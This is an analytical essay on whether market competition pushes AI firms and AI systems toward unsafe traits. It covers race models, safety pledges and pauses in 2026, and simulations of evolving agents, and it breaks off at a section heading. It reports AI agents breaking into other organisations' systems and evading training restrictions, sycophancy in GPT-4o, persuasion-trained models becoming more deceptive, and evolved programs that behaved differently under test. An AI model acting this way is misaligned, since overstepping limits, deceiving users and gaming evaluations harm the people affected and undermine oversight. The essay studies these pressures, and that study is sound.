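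Recent biological work on domestication supports his history but weakens the reassurance he draws from it. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, reject the common assumption that domestic species are those under human control. National Geographic gives feral hogs and dogs as examples of domestic populations that people do not always control. Spengler, Tang and Dal Corso (2025) describe how researchers have moved from explaining domestication as a rapid, conscious process to explaining it as a slow, unconscious one. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic species become feral, adds that domestication is not always a one-way process.

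If people often changed plants and animals without planning to, domestication does not guarantee the foresight that Boudry and Friederich rely on to distinguish breeding from blind selection. A breeder who does not know which traits he is favouring cannot deliberately exclude the harmful ones. AI users might similarly keep choosing models that flatter them, and so make flattery more common without meaning to.

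Other breeders may choose a harmful trait knowingly. Müller and colleagues point out that platforms may select AI for its ability to hold people's attention, and attackers may select it for offensive ability. Boudry accepts this and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He argues that such harm comes from human intentions, such as profit, and not from blind evolution. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects AI to develop an animal's instincts, but in making it he concedes much of the wider worry about competition, because the tobacco companies did harm even with full control over their products.

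Variety among breeders does not solve this problem if some traits give their owners an advantage. Someone else breeding rottweilers does not put a spaniel breeder out of business, but a company with a cautious agent may lose customers to one with a ruthless agent. If cautious systems multiply by 1.5 each round and ruthless ones by 2.0, as in the earlier example, ruthless agents that start at 5% of the total become a majority after 11 rounds. This happens even if every breeder gets exactly what it wants and no system escapes or deceives anyone.

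Regulators could keep competition from favoring ruthless AI agents by making ruthlessness unprofitable, as liability helped make carelessness unprofitable for airlines. Developers, as the breeders, could also agree to reject the trait. Without either measure, a developer that dislikes ruthless agents may have to choose between producing them and losing market share to developers that do.

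## Does competition override what AI companies intend?

How much a developer loses by being cautious depends partly on how its rivals respond. Economists and AI researchers have modelled the choice between caution and speed, and in 2026 the leading companies' decisions began to provide evidence about it.

### A race in which every team fears disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

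Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

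Their formulas imply the following risks of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning safely. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer precautions, since a close rival could overtake it by being less careful. Risk falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than recklessness. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk if μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and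 a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

All these teams want to avoid a disaster, but they may still make one likely. But enmity is also a matter of intent, and with five teams, μ at 1 and no information, the risk disappears if enmity falls to 0.2. So intentions matter in this model, but fearing disaster protects people less than being willing to let another team win. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between teams, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

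### More firms and fewer precautions

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of that total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

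Once the number of competing firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had left the market, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If it leaves the race, its rivals continue and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, so it expects to lose 30. If it stays, the risk rises to 32%, but it also has an even chance of winning a prize worth 20 if no catastrophe happens. It then expects to lose 32 and gain 6.8, for a net loss of 25.2. The firm does better by staying, although it would do better still if nobody raced.

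Safety in this model also depends on firms' resources. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but more dangerous if it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation, or a cautious public project, can sometimes improve the outcome. If a company can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too.

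Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can achieve. His working paper uses illustrative numbers to model three AI laboratories from the point at which AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point at which it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, they spend half their computing power on making AI more capable and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. If only one laboratory slows to the pace set by that rule, the other two still spend 35% of their computing power on making AI more capable, and the risk falls to 57%. This is about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would achieve.

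The difference comes from how each laboratory weighs the gains and losses from waiting. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the accumulated hazard by 0.0025, which makes up for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, because it counts only a third of the hazard it adds, with its rivals bearing the rest, and because a delay gives those rivals a better chance of winning the market. Gan finds that, with three laboratories, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the winner's prize is more than three times what each laboratory would keep anyway. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

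These figures don't measure how competitive the real industry is. The 75% comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that his laboratories choose to spend half their computing power on research. His model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race. When he lowers the risk of full-speed development to 25%, the contest's share of the difference between racing and the common rule falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over two ways of calculating it.

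### When rivals restrain one another

Companies can also watch their rivals and change course. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their development speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm developing at full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

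If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (an arrangement in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). If the danger is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, where the leading firm pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

Suppose two AI firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race, but by 6% if both advance only as fast as safety does. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than 4% a year, both firms would do better by holding back. They might still race, because a firm that expects its rival to race may gain nothing by holding back alone.

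Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that information adds to the danger, but teams in their older model choose their precautions once, so they can use information only to judge how much they would gain from recklessness. Firms that can react to a rival may use the same information to check that it is keeping its side of a bargain.

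Neither result means a decent company must behave recklessly. Whether it can slow down depends on how dangerous the leading companies think AI is, how much they would lose by coming second, and how soon they would notice a rival breaking away.

### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

The clearest evidence for competition overriding intent is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a safety pledge. The company had made the pledge in 2023 in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. After the 2023 policy, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks.

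Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now separates the measures the company will take regardless of its rivals from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. It gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

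This looks like the process that Hendrycks describes, but Anthropic concedes in its policy that the feared situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the policy because of what it expected competition to do, which in Alchian's terms is foresight rather than selection. It had not first paused and lost its place to a careless rival.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. Its second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. They also write that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a new threshold, because reaching one could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

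Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives more weight to such flaws than to competition. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the revision was mainly about learning from mistakes in the policy's design. The next security level would have required Anthropic to protect its models' weights against state-backed attackers. He thought the company could not do this in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar.

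He allows that such a slowdown might be right if the rest of the industry were sure to do the same, but he finds this implausible and says he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm the public enough to change policy, since a company may spend a long time unable to show that its models are safe before it can show that they are dangerous.

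By withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic avoided a burden it might have faced later, and it kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. The new approach has lasted through several revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still contains an appendix on commitments that depend on competitors.

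Another dispute that February shows that Anthropic could refuse a powerful customer. According to Fudan University, the US Department of Defense asked the company to remove restrictions from its contract, and Anthropic declined. On 27 February, three days after the new safety policy took effect, the president directed federal agencies to suspend their use of Anthropic's technology. The defence secretary also named the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign strategic competitors, and Anthropic went to court.

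So Anthropic accepted a serious loss on principle despite competitive pressure. But losing a customer is different from falling behind the leading AI developers, and the refusal may also have helped Anthropic commercially, because its public limits had become part of its brand.

### The pauses of 2026

Competition does not always override caution. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies paused some of their training despite competition from rivals. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that both companies also arranged to work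 with METR, an independent evaluation group, on outside reviews.

Both companies therefore paused within weeks of each other, each in response to its own incidents. Nobody has published how far the pauses set the companies back, but judging by Gan's numbers, a short pause may do little harm. With three equal laboratories, each has a one-in-three chance of winning the market. If one falls two weeks behind, its chance drops to about 32.5%, and if it falls a year behind, to about 17%. If all three stop for the same time, their chances stay the same. A company can thus pause briefly in good faith and still find a long pause too damaging unless others join it.

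OpenAI went further in September. After an agent evaded internet restrictions during training, the company said it would stop other training and some uses of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

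This is better evidence than the August pause against the claim that competition overrides what companies intend, because OpenAI gave up a planned product and accepted a delay of unknown length. It does not show that good intentions caused the decision. A company whose agents attack other organisations may also stop out of fear of lawsuits, regulation or a damaged reputation. These are selection pressures too, and here they favoured caution.

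The pauses followed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI development if necessary. Fortune reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, and that some people in the industry credited it with the pauses, including Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher. Roon nevertheless urged companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of their systems, which implies that this time they had stopped only after something went wrong.

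In September Dario Amodei argued for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter. The rivals matched one another quickly, but their statements involved little sacrifice and did not oblige any company to slow down.

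Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies from new competitors. Bueno de Mesquita offers a less cynical reason why a company might want regulation, though it doesn't depend on public spirit either. Rules for everybody would relieve the company of the pressure to sacrifice safety. A call for regulation could therefore reflect real fear, self-interest, or both.

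### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes its four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and puts no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

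The audits show that rivals will voluntarily accept common procedures. Gan argues that the audits will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from arriving early. If the audits led all three laboratories in his model to raise the share of their computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would also race faster, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share and a common limit on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

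Gan may underestimate the accord, because an auditor's warning could persuade a board to hold back an AI system, and his model doesn't include such decisions. But companies don't have to publish their audit results. If they keep them private, the accord will do little to give rivals the early view of one another's capabilities that makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Competition law might also hinder a stronger agreement. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US authorities judge many joint standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, so companies may have more room to agree on safety standards than on prices or output. Rivals could reasonably hesitate to agree on a slower pace without the government's approval, but a government that wanted a slower pace could remove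 that obstacle.

### Telling compulsion from excuse

A company that blames competition may be telling the truth, or it may be defending something it wanted to do anyway. Alchian's point that a firm needs a profit, not the largest possible one, helps tell these apart. Suppose a company earns 10 a year, and a safety measure would cost it 1 if every company adopted it but 6 if it acted alone and lost customers. Competition puts this company under pressure but doesn't compel it to skip the measure, because it could act alone and still earn 4. A company that earned only 5 would be compelled, because acting alone would eventually put it out of business.

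Frontier AI companies may have less freedom than their revenue suggests, because they rely on investors who expect them to stay near the front. A week before Anthropic withdrew its pledge, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". The statement shows how he saw the company's position, but to judge the pressure for themselves, outsiders would need to know how much money or computing power the company would lose by pausing.

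It also matters what a company would do if it knew its rivals would slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma. It holds that racing is not in a country's or company's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, a company that keeps racing after its rivals have credibly slowed down cannot say that they forced it to.

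Anthropic has made promises that could test whether competition overrides a company's intentions. Its policy says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case for safety. If all its competitors can show strong safeguards, it will delay if necessary to match them. If either condition held and Anthropic went ahead without meeting the matching standard, competition would be a poor excuse. But Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. An outside body with access to several companies' unreleased models could make these promises much easier to check.

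Another test is whether a company takes inexpensive precautions. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, and they expect such measures to cost relatively little. A company may have a good case for blaming its rivals when it refuses to pause alone for several years, but not when it neglects measures like these. Williams and Freund also argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Its campaign would be most convincing if it sought rules that restrict its own next model as well as its competitors'.

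By these standards, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge looks more like a choice made under pressure than compulsion. The situation it feared had not arisen, and the person who led the change favoured it partly for other reasons. Yet he also thought that a long pause would be unwise unless others joined it, as the race models would predict. OpenAI's September pause may be a harder test. The company's intentions will have withstood some competition if it resumes training once it can show that the new safeguards work, but not if it resumes without them because a rival has moved ahead.

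## What do markets and users select for in AI systems?

Competition selects among AI systems as well as among the companies that sell them. Researchers have tested, mostly in simulations, which traits it favors, and OpenAI has published a frank account of a case involving real users.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over customers, voters and social-media users. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and posts about news articles. El and Zou used GPT-4o mini to simulate an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person compared two messages, commented on both and picked one.

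El and Zou tried two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns from the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and the losing message is thrown away. Text feedback adds an exercise in which the model also learns to predict what each member of the audience thought. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on 1,024 new examples per task, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. With text feedback, they got these results:

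| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

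Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Another reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the article said at least 78. Both models also produced more populist campaign rhetoric and more posts encouraging harmful behaviour.

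The paper's headline figures make the trade-off look neater than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from Llama trained with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from Llama trained with text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%.

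Lying also cannot explain most of the success in sales. After text feedback, Llama won about 59 more contests per thousand, but only about 3 more of its pitches per thousand contained a false claim. Even if all 3 turned a loss into a win, the other 56 wins must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration that GPT-4o did not flag. A seller could probably discard the false pitches and keep most of the gain. Lying may have mattered more on social media, where Qwen won about 75 more contests per thousand and wrote about 31 more misleading posts per thousand.

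The trained Llama's persuasion also worked on human judges, who preferred its product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the judges never received the product, so they could not return it, leave a bad review or sue over deceptive sales practices, which US law prohibits. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented facts. The results also depended on the simulated audience. When El and Zou described its members only by traits such as age, education and income, populism and false product claims still increased on average, but election disinformation did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

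Larger models can also become more deceptive as they compete. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and revised their own strategies. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while a measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. But its bids were already highly deceptive when it was losing nearly every contract, so its later success must have depended on better lies or better bidding, not just more lying.

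### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, or more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Users complained that it supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

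OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models to give more of the answers that score well on several measures, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main measure, which had limited sycophancy. Before the release, it tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response.

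So users' preferences influenced both the training and the decision to release the update, and OpenAI overruled them only after the public complained. It then promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even if user tests looked good. The complaints also show that ratings of single answers are a poor guide to what people want from an assistant, because someone may enjoy one flattering reply and still object to a chatbot that praises everything.

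OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative and other work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

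OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by then, so this could have been several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have chosen it if everyone could. Shortly before it disappeared, some users were building their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

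Some of what these users liked about GPT-4o outlasted the model. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and let users adjust the models' warmth and enthusiasm. Selection therefore still favored GPT-4o's warmth after it stopped favoring GPT-4o as a product. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, just as a friend can be kind and still disagree, but OpenAI's statements don't show how well it separated the two.

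Users may not want ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investing and sharing money, sometimes after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

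Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. The ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no clear increase in sycophancy over time. They suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. On average, the ordinary chatbot also moved people away from their initial inclinations, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the flattery. But people making a few decisions in an experiment may respond differently from people who have confided in the same chatbot for months.

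### When agents compete over many generations

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1992 onwards on computer programs that copy themselves and evolve by natural selection. In a well-known case, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop such programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The programs eventually evolved to copy themselves slowly during the test and quickly elsewhere. Ofria had meant to select for slow copying in general, but his procedure rewarded it only during the test.

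Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) produced a similar mismatch with language models in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers copied the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, altered them, and gave them to a replacement.

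In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, they charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) an agent produced, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Working through a problem takes tokens, so the agents that survived had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents could not have planned this, because nobody told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right. In a control population, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant.

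Customers who checked the answers would soon stop using a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues found that agents in the accurate population used 283 more tokens per answer than those in the low-token population, but made 84 fewer mistakes per hundred answers. If a market charged one unit per token and also fined mistakes, the accurate agents would do better with any fine above about 340 units per mistake. If customers caught only one mistake in five, the fine would have to exceed about 1,700 units. The study used only one model, so other models might adapt differently.

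Selection can also spread cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents decide how much of their money to give away, with each recipient getting twice what the donor gave. After each game, the more successful half survived and passed on advice to the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and it decreased with GPT-4o.

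*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models from three companies, and cooperation fared better. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In simulated populations of 12 agents, more successful strategies then spread until one type had taken over. When the three types began in equal numbers, cooperative strategies took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style. Neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two.

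Selection hardly favoured or disfavoured aggression when 8 of the 12 agents began as aggressive and each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed by mistake. Averaged over the twelve combinations, aggressive agents took over the population 64.5% of the time. With that head start, they would have done so about 67% of the time by luck alone.

Larger groups make cooperation harder. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each picked one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the good of the group. Users tended to copy others who earned more. In one game, agents could contribute to a shared fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the group. About 40% of users ended up with cooperative instructions in groups of 4, but only 11% did in groups of 64. An agent that contributes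 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Selfish instructions also dominated the large groups in the other two games, whichever model was most popular.

Suitable rules can make cooperation the better choice for each player. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that six recent models consistently chose not to cooperate in one-off games. In its prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector transfer 1.5 points to the other player, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting, and a player facing a defector gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

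When Tewolde and colleagues let more successful models spread under rules like these, cooperation increased substantially. Contracts and trusted mediators who could make decisions for the players worked best. These arrangements worked in mixed populations of models, so they did not depend on one company's training. But cooperation among AI agents may not help people. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which two selling agents learned to coordinate prices, which would leave customers worse off.

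### Which harms buyers punish

Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out deceitful AI systems, much as people weeded out aggressive dogs. The evidence best supports this expectation when the person choosing the system also suffers the harm and can recognise it. People disliked the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment, and the complaints about GPT-4o led OpenAI to withdraw its update within days. Customers can also leave easily. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of AI assistant users, more than four in five respondents used at least two assistants and could switch by opening another browser tab.

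Buyers have less reason to reject a system that harms other people, such as a sales agent that misleads customers or a campaign tool that spreads disinformation. El and Zou point out that companies may have to pay for such harm only if a court finds them liable.

Developers can refuse to serve such buyers. OpenAI blocked the job when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through its service. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. They could still train Qwen and Llama to win elections, because those models' weights are public.

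People may also let AI choose for them. El and Zou consider a future in which AI assistants shop for people, so sellers train their models to persuade other models. An assistant that compared every pitch with the product's specifications could have caught the false claim about silicone more reliably than a hurried shopper. But El and Zou also note that a model judging text may prefer text that resembles its own. Sellers might then do best by imitating the buying model's style, even if no shopper had asked for it.

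## Can selection favour AI systems that benefit people?

Buyers have good reason to reward AI systems that help them, but less reason to reward systems that help anyone else. Lo and Zhao ask whether selection could still favour AI systems that benefit people in general. Their preprint of 18 November 2026 contains the kind of formal model that Cowen wanted from Hendrycks, and it tests Butler's conjecture that machines would be kind to people while the machines depended on them.

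### Helping people as insurance

In the model, each copy of an AI system earns resources, such as revenue, that can pay for more copies. A copy can spend all its resources on replicating itself, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed action, or give up a fraction c of them to provide a service to people, such as public-health work. They call the second option aligned action, so "alignment" here means giving up resources to benefit people, whatever the system's owner intends. The copies in a lineage share a policy, under which a fraction f of them take the aligned action in each round of training and deployment.

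Most rounds are normal, but with probability p a shock hits every copy in the lineage at once. The shock might be a flaw in the weights they share, a power failure or a coordinated shutdown. People then restore each aligned copy with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s. Their targeting accuracy, s, is 1/2 if they restore copies without regard to behaviour, and 1 if they restore every copy that helped them and no others. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1.

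A copy that people restore leaves hH successors, and each copy leaves another hA through the lineage's own means of recovery. People may also reward copies in normal rounds, with the same accuracy. The reward, B, is a fraction of what a copy earns. If a self-directed copy can pay for m successors in a normal round without any reward, the average numbers of successors are:

| | After a shock | In a normal round |
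|---|---|---|
| Aligned copy | s·hH + hA | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − s)hH + hA | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

Growth compounds from round to round, so one very bad round can undo many good ones. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy ends with nothing, although its average growth factor is 1.8. Lo and Zhao therefore average the logarithm of the growth factor, since adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the factors. Over enough rounds, the lineage with the highest average logarithm outgrows the others.

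*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with a lineage whose copies can either pursue a task or follow a rule of conduct. Pursuing the task succeeds in 80% of rounds and following the rule succeeds in the other 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. If every copy pursues the task, the average success rate is 80%, but the lineage dies out the first time the rule was the right choice. The lineage grows fastest if 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though this lowers the average success rate to 68%.

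Helping people can protect a lineage in the same way. It costs something in normal rounds, like an insurance premium, and pays out after a shock. No copy has to care about people or expect the shock. Without rewards, the lineage's average log growth is:

p log[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − fc)]

A larger f raises the first part and lowers the second. Growth is highest where the two effects balance, at p·r·hH/[(1 − s)hH + hA + f·r·hH] = (1 − p)c/(1 − fc). Solving for f gives the aligned share that selection favours:

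f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

If this value is below 0, the favoured share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises if shocks are more common or help takes fewer resources. The second term lowers the result to account for self-directed copies that people restore anyway, and the third lowers it to account for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

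Suppose shocks come in 2% of rounds and helping costs a copy 10% of its resources. The favoured shares are then:

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-restoration relative to people's (hA/hH) | Reward (B) | Favoured aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 89% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.125 | 100% |

These numbers are illustrative. Lo and Zhao know of no record of events like the model's shocks from which anyone could estimate p. But the example shows that the insurance is fragile. Without rewards, selection favours giving no help if people's accuracy is below about 86%, even when the lineage cannot restore itself. If the lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about a fifth of what people provide, even perfect accuracy is not enough for selection to favour helping.

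### Regular rewards

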